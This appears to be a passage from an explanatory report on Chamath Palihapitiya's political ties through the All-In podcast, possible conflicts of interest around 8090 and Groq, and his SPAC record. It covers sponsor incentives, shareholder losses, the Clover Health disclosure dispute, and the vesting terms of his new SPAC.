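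Accounts differ on who hosted the event. SFist writes that Visa and the New York Stock Exchange ended up hosting it, which suggests that All-In lost the event. But Nusca (2025), in *It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar*, describes All-In as a co-host, which fits better with what Wiles reportedly asked for.

Sacks's lawyers said that the Times had falsely implied that All-In sought financial gain from the summit, and that he had given up any podcast revenue tied to AI or crypto companies. Sacks also complained of "nonexistent promises of access to the president". He may be right in a narrow sense, since the quoted wording offers a reception at an event with Trump, not a meeting with him. But the proposal priced the package at $1 million, which makes it harder to see as unrelated to financial gain. Even if Sacks gave up his share of that revenue, his co-hosts would still be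 free to take theirs.

The Times estimated that ticket sales for All-In's annual conference in Los Angeles rose from about $15 million in 2024 to about $21 million in 2025. Sacks's government position probably helped, but the show already had six million downloads a month, and higher prices or a bigger hall would also raise sales. If the hosts share the profits, this is the most direct way Palihapitiya gained from Sacks's position. But the increase was about $6 million before costs, split among several people, and Palihapitiya's Groq payout was probably hundreds of times larger than his share.

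The podcast's access to Trump has continued. On 14 September 2026, two days after Palihapitiya accused Anthropic's chief executive of trying to stop open source, Huang interrupted an interview at the All-In Summit to take a call from the president. Trump told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

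### Palihapitiya's own position

Palihapitiya had no official duties that his investments could conflict with, so critics have to show something different about him than about Sacks. The clearest connection between the two men now is Palihapitiya's company 8090, which two members of the president's science council have a financial reason to want to succeed. That shared investment doesn't show whether anyone helped 8090 win its government work, though contract records could.

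The accounts of the Times investigation in The Daily Beast, TheWrap and SFist do not describe any policy made to benefit Palihapitiya. Light regulation may well benefit 8090, but it also benefits thousands of other companies.

Some people suspect that political ties helped the Groq deal. A connection is possible, since the Times reported that the policies Sacks promoted could bring Nvidia and other chip makers up to $200 billion in new sales, and Nvidia and Groq announced their deal less than a month later. But that isn't evidence of a political favour, and Nvidia had a commercial reason to want Groq's technology. Trump's own Justice Department is also investigating the deal, which would be odd if the deal were a favour, although news of the inquiry came after most of the money was due.

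Palihapitiya might have come under the conflict rules himself. When Trump said in September 2026 that he wanted a new AI czar, Curi listed Palihapitiya among the names to watch and warned that private holdings would be a problem for many candidates from the industry. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. If Palihapitiya had taken the job as a special government employee, he would have had to sell his stake in 8090, stay out of decisions that affected it, or ask for a waiver like the ones Sacks received.

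## The SPAC record and his later admission about incentives

Before his AI commentary, Palihapitiya was best known as the "SPAC King". A SPAC, or special-purpose acquisition company, is a listed shell that raises cash from investors and merges with a private firm to take it public. Axios' *Chamath Palihapitiya returns to the SPAC game* (2025) counts ten SPACs sponsored by him, which raised over $6.3 billion and bought six companies. Most of those companies then lost most of their value, while his own firm made a large profit. Critics treat this as a reason to be careful when he praises something he owns.

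### How a sponsor can profit when shareholders lose

A SPAC sells its shares at $10 each and puts the money in a trust. Its sponsor, the person or firm that set it up, usually has two years to find a company to merge with. Shareholders who don't like the choice can hand back their shares before the merger for about $10 each plus interest. If the sponsor finds nothing, everyone who bought shares in the offering gets that money back.

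The sponsor's reward is the promote, a block of founder shares that usually makes up 20% of the SPAC's stock and costs almost nothing. Suppose a SPAC sells 40 million shares to the public at $10, raising $400 million, and its sponsor buys 10 million founder shares for $25,000. The SPAC merges with a weak company and the price falls to $2. The public's shares are now worth $80 million, $320 million less than investors paid. The sponsor's shares are worth $20 million, 800 times what they cost.

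The sponsor would still prefer a good merger, since at $20 a share the promote would be worth $200 million. But without a merger, the promote is worth nothing and the sponsor loses what it spent running the SPAC. So a sponsor near the deadline can do better from a bad deal than from none, even though shareholders would be better off getting their money back.

A report from Senator Warren's office found that sponsors earned an average return of 958% between 2019 and 2021, even though the companies they took public consistently did worse than the market. In one deal by another sponsor, Michael Klein, a $25,000 stake became shares worth more than $275 million.

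### What happened to the companies

Six of Palihapitiya's SPACs were named Social Capital Hedosophia, after his firm and its London partner. Four of them took Virgin Galactic, Opendoor, Clover Health and SoFi public, and he closed the other two in 2022. He also sponsored four biotech SPACs with the hedge fund Suvretta. Two of these merged with Akili, which made a video game to treat attention disorders, and ProKidney, which develops a cell therapy for kidney disease. The other two never merged with a company.

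The table shows how a buyer who paid $10 in the original offering and held until August 2025 would have fared. Most of the loss figures come from TBPN Digest (2025), a machine-written summary of a technology show, and the SoFi and ProKidney figures are calculated from prices in Axios. The figure for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, excludes dividends.

| Company | SPAC's share offering | Change from $10 | S&P 500 over the same period |
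|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin Galactic | September 2017 | −99% | about +155% |
| Opendoor | April 2020 | −64% | about +130% |
| Clover Health | April 2020 | −75% | about +130% |
| SoFi | October 2020 | +128% | about +85% |
| Akili | mid-2021 | −96% (sold in 2024) | about +30% |
| ProKidney | mid-2021 | worse than −60% | about +50% |

SoFi, an online lender, is the one clear success, and even its shares fell from about $25 to $3 before they recovered. Opendoor, which buys and resells houses, has been more volatile. Its shares sank to around 50 cents in June 2025, and within a month of the date in the table, a rally among small investors briefly took them back above $10.

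The six completed deals returned an average of −44.9%, according to an analysis carried by the trading platform Webull. The average rises to −26.2% when the four SPACs that returned their cash are included. Palihapitiya also invested in eight mergers by other sponsors through PIPEs, which are private purchases of shares in a listed company, and those returned 1.3% on average. His record looks less bad when all these deals are counted, but the six completed deals are the ones where he chose the company and received a promote.

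His own results were very different, as the Webull analysis points out, because he had founder shares and sold many of his holdings early. In March 2021, he sold his remaining personal stake in Virgin Galactic for about $213 million. Newcomer reports that Palihapitiya said his company made roughly $750 million from the SPAC boom. But Newcomer also estimates that his investments in Clover, ProKidney and Akili had probably lost more than $100 million by May 2024.

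### Clover Health and the Justice Department inquiry

The most serious accusation about a single deal concerns Clover, which sells Medicare health plans to older Americans. Palihapitiya had promoted the company on television and on Twitter. In February 2021, four weeks after the merger, Hindenburg Research published a long report attacking it. Hindenburg was known for betting against the companies it investigated, but it said it had no position in Clover.

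Its main charge was that Clover and Palihapitiya had not told investors about a Justice Department inquiry. The department had sent Clover a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over information, about matters including possible kickbacks and Clover's marketing practices. Clover replied the next day that it had known of the inquiry and that such requests were common in its industry. It said that it and its lawyers had not considered this one material, meaning important enough that the law required disclosure. Clover also announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission had begun its own investigation.

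Shareholders filed a class action, which Clover settled in 2023 for $22 million without admitting wrongdoing. It settled related suits by agreeing to governance changes. No court therefore decided whether the inquiry was material. But even if Clover was right about the law, many shareholders choosing between keeping their shares and taking back $10 would surely have wanted to know about the inquiry.

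### From low interest rates to "grossly misaligned"

Palihapitiya at first blamed the market. In October 2022 he told Axios that more than a decade of zero interest rates had "perverted the markets and distorted reality", and that SPACs had fallen along with everything else. He also said that small investors had held all kinds of shares for too long.

He was partly right, because many young companies with no profits crashed in 2022, regardless of how they had gone public. But Fortune (2021) reported that all six Hedosophia SPACs had already fallen further than the average SPAC between mid-February and April 2021, when an index of SPACs lost 23%. The Federal Reserve didn't start raising rates until almost a year later, although bond yields were already climbing. The wider market has also long since recovered from 2022, but most of his companies have not.

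The best evidence in his favor from that period is that he closed the two Hedosophia SPACs that had no target, giving up any promote on the roughly $1.6 billion they held. A sponsor who would do any deal to get paid would have bought something. The Information reported that he couldn't find an attractive business, and it took his retreat as a sign that the SPAC fad was over. Deals worth having were also getting harder to close by then. The finance professor Jay Ritter said that in most of that year's mergers, shareholders had taken back 80% or more of the cash, which left the target merging with a nearly empty shell.

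In his 2023 annual letter, Palihapitiya told founders they would be judged on profits and market leadership, and warned them against chasing the latest fad. Fortune (2023) wrote that few investors were more closely associated with the excesses he was criticising. That August he posted that he was "in the arena trying stuff" and that some of it would work and some wouldn't. Newcomer responded by calling him "The Scam in the Arena".

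In June 2026 he changed his position and volunteered to Axios that his incentives had been "grossly misaligned", because "I could do a deal and still get paid". He said journalists had pressed him on this for years and he had been "too insecure to admit it". But he still defended how he had chosen the companies, saying "I don't think I did bad deals in the way I underwrote them". Underwriting here means working out what a company is worth before buying it.

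The two halves of this answer don't fit together well. Misaligned incentives matter because they can affect which companies a sponsor finds convincing without his noticing. Palihapitiya could be right that his analysis was careful, but he is badly placed to judge, and losses in five of six deals weaken his claim. The admission also did him little harm, because by then he had a new SPAC whose main selling point was that it fixed the problem.

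### American Exceptionalism Acquisition Corp.

Palihapitiya filed for his new SPAC, American Exceptionalism Acquisition Corp. A, in August 2025. It targets companies in energy, AI, decentralised finance and defence. He had planned to raise $250 million, but the September offering raised $345 million. IFR's *SPAC King hails American exceptionalism on return* (2025) called the SPAC's structure exceptional but its pitch blatantly aimed at Trump's supporters.

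The SPAC issued no warrants, which dilute other shareholders by letting their holders buy more shares later at a fixed price. The promote is 30% of the stock instead of the usual 20%, and the sponsor again paid $25,000 for it. However, the sponsor gets full rights to these founder shares only if the share price rises far enough after a merger. It gets one third at $15, which is 50% above the offer price, another third at $17.50 and the rest at $20.

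American Exceptionalism Acquisition Corp. A's annual report, *Form 10-K*, lists about 14.8 million founder shares. If the price settles at $2, as in the earlier example, without ever having reached $15, they pay nothing. At $15, a third of them would have vested and would be worth about $74 million, compared with about $129 million for an ordinary 20% promote. At $20, all of them would have vested and would be worth about $296 million, compared with about $173 million for the ordinary promote. So Palihapitiya gets less than a normal sponsor for a modest success and a good deal more for a big one.

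This is an improvement, but it rewards a high share price even if the price doesn't last. Virgin Galactic, Opendoor and Clover all traded above $20 in 2021, after their mergers, and then collapsed. Clover stayed above $20 for only about a day, so a rule that the price must hold for several weeks would have excluded it. Virgin Galactic and Opendoor stayed above $20 for months. Under the new vesting rule, the sponsor would probably have received every founder share in those two deals, and shareholders who held on would have lost just as much.

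Under an exception in the annual report, the founder shares also convert into ordinary shares if control of the merged company changes hands, even if the price has not reached the first threshold. If that applies at any price, the original buyers would lose 40% of their money in a takeover at $6, while the sponsor's side would get shares worth about $89 million. The report warns that the low price of the founder shares could let insiders profit from a target that later declines, and presents the vesting rule as a way to reduce that risk.

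Palihapitiya also told small investors to stay away. "No crying in the casino," he wrote in the filing. According to *Chamath warns retail investors to avoid his new SPAC* (2025), institutions bought 98.7% of the offering. Anyone can still buy the shares on the New York Stock Exchange, so this protects small investors only in the initial sale.

In June 2026 he hinted to Axios that he had found a target but was still checking and negotiating. The SPAC had not announced a merger by mid-November. Weiss Ratings' *American Exceptionalism Acquisition Corp. A* shows a price of $10.60, not much more than the cash and interest behind each share, so investors were paying very little for the prospect of a deal. The SPAC has until 29 September 2027 to complete a merger, or three months longer if it has signed an agreement by then. Equibles' *AEXA · American Exceptionalism Acquisition Corp. A · Debt*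 quotes an August filing in which the SPAC reported substantial doubt that it could continue for another year, a standard warning for a SPAC nearing its deadline.

### What the SPACs say about his AI commentary

Palihapitiya's named critics mostly leave readers to connect his SPAC record to his AI commentary. Newcomer covers both the SPACs and Groq in one article, but describes Groq as a possible winner and doesn't use the SPAC losses against his views on AI. The Next Web reports the "grossly misaligned" remark alongside his opinions on Meta and jobs, but doesn't argue that the remark undermines those opinions.

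The SPAC record is relevant to how he promotes things he profits from. He publicly recommended companies while holding shares that had cost him almost nothing, and he denied for years that this was a problem. If he now said that his stake in 8090 had no effect on his views about open models, what he told Axios about the SPACs would make that assurance less credible. It would still have some credibility, because people do learn from such experiences and the new SPAC's terms suggest that he learned something.

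His SPAC results don't show whether closed models are overpriced or whether identity checks would stop distillation. They are slightly more relevant to his forecasts about particular companies, such as that Groq would deploy 1.5 million chips, because he also promoted the SPAC mergers with forecasts of rapid growth. But the sample is small and excludes Groq, which made his investors a great deal of money.

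Listeners who believed him about Clover could buy its shares, but 8090 is private, so his AI commentary has not exposed them to the same kind of loss. The new SPAC could change this. Its rules allow it to merge with a company connected to its managers if an independent firm gives an opinion that the price is fair. Its chief executive, Steven Trieu, is also 8090's finance chief and, according to the annual report, sat on Groq's board as of March 2026. If the SPAC merges with an AI company, Palihapitiya will be discussing AI every week on a popular podcast while his side stands to receive up to 14.8 million shares, depending on the company's share price.
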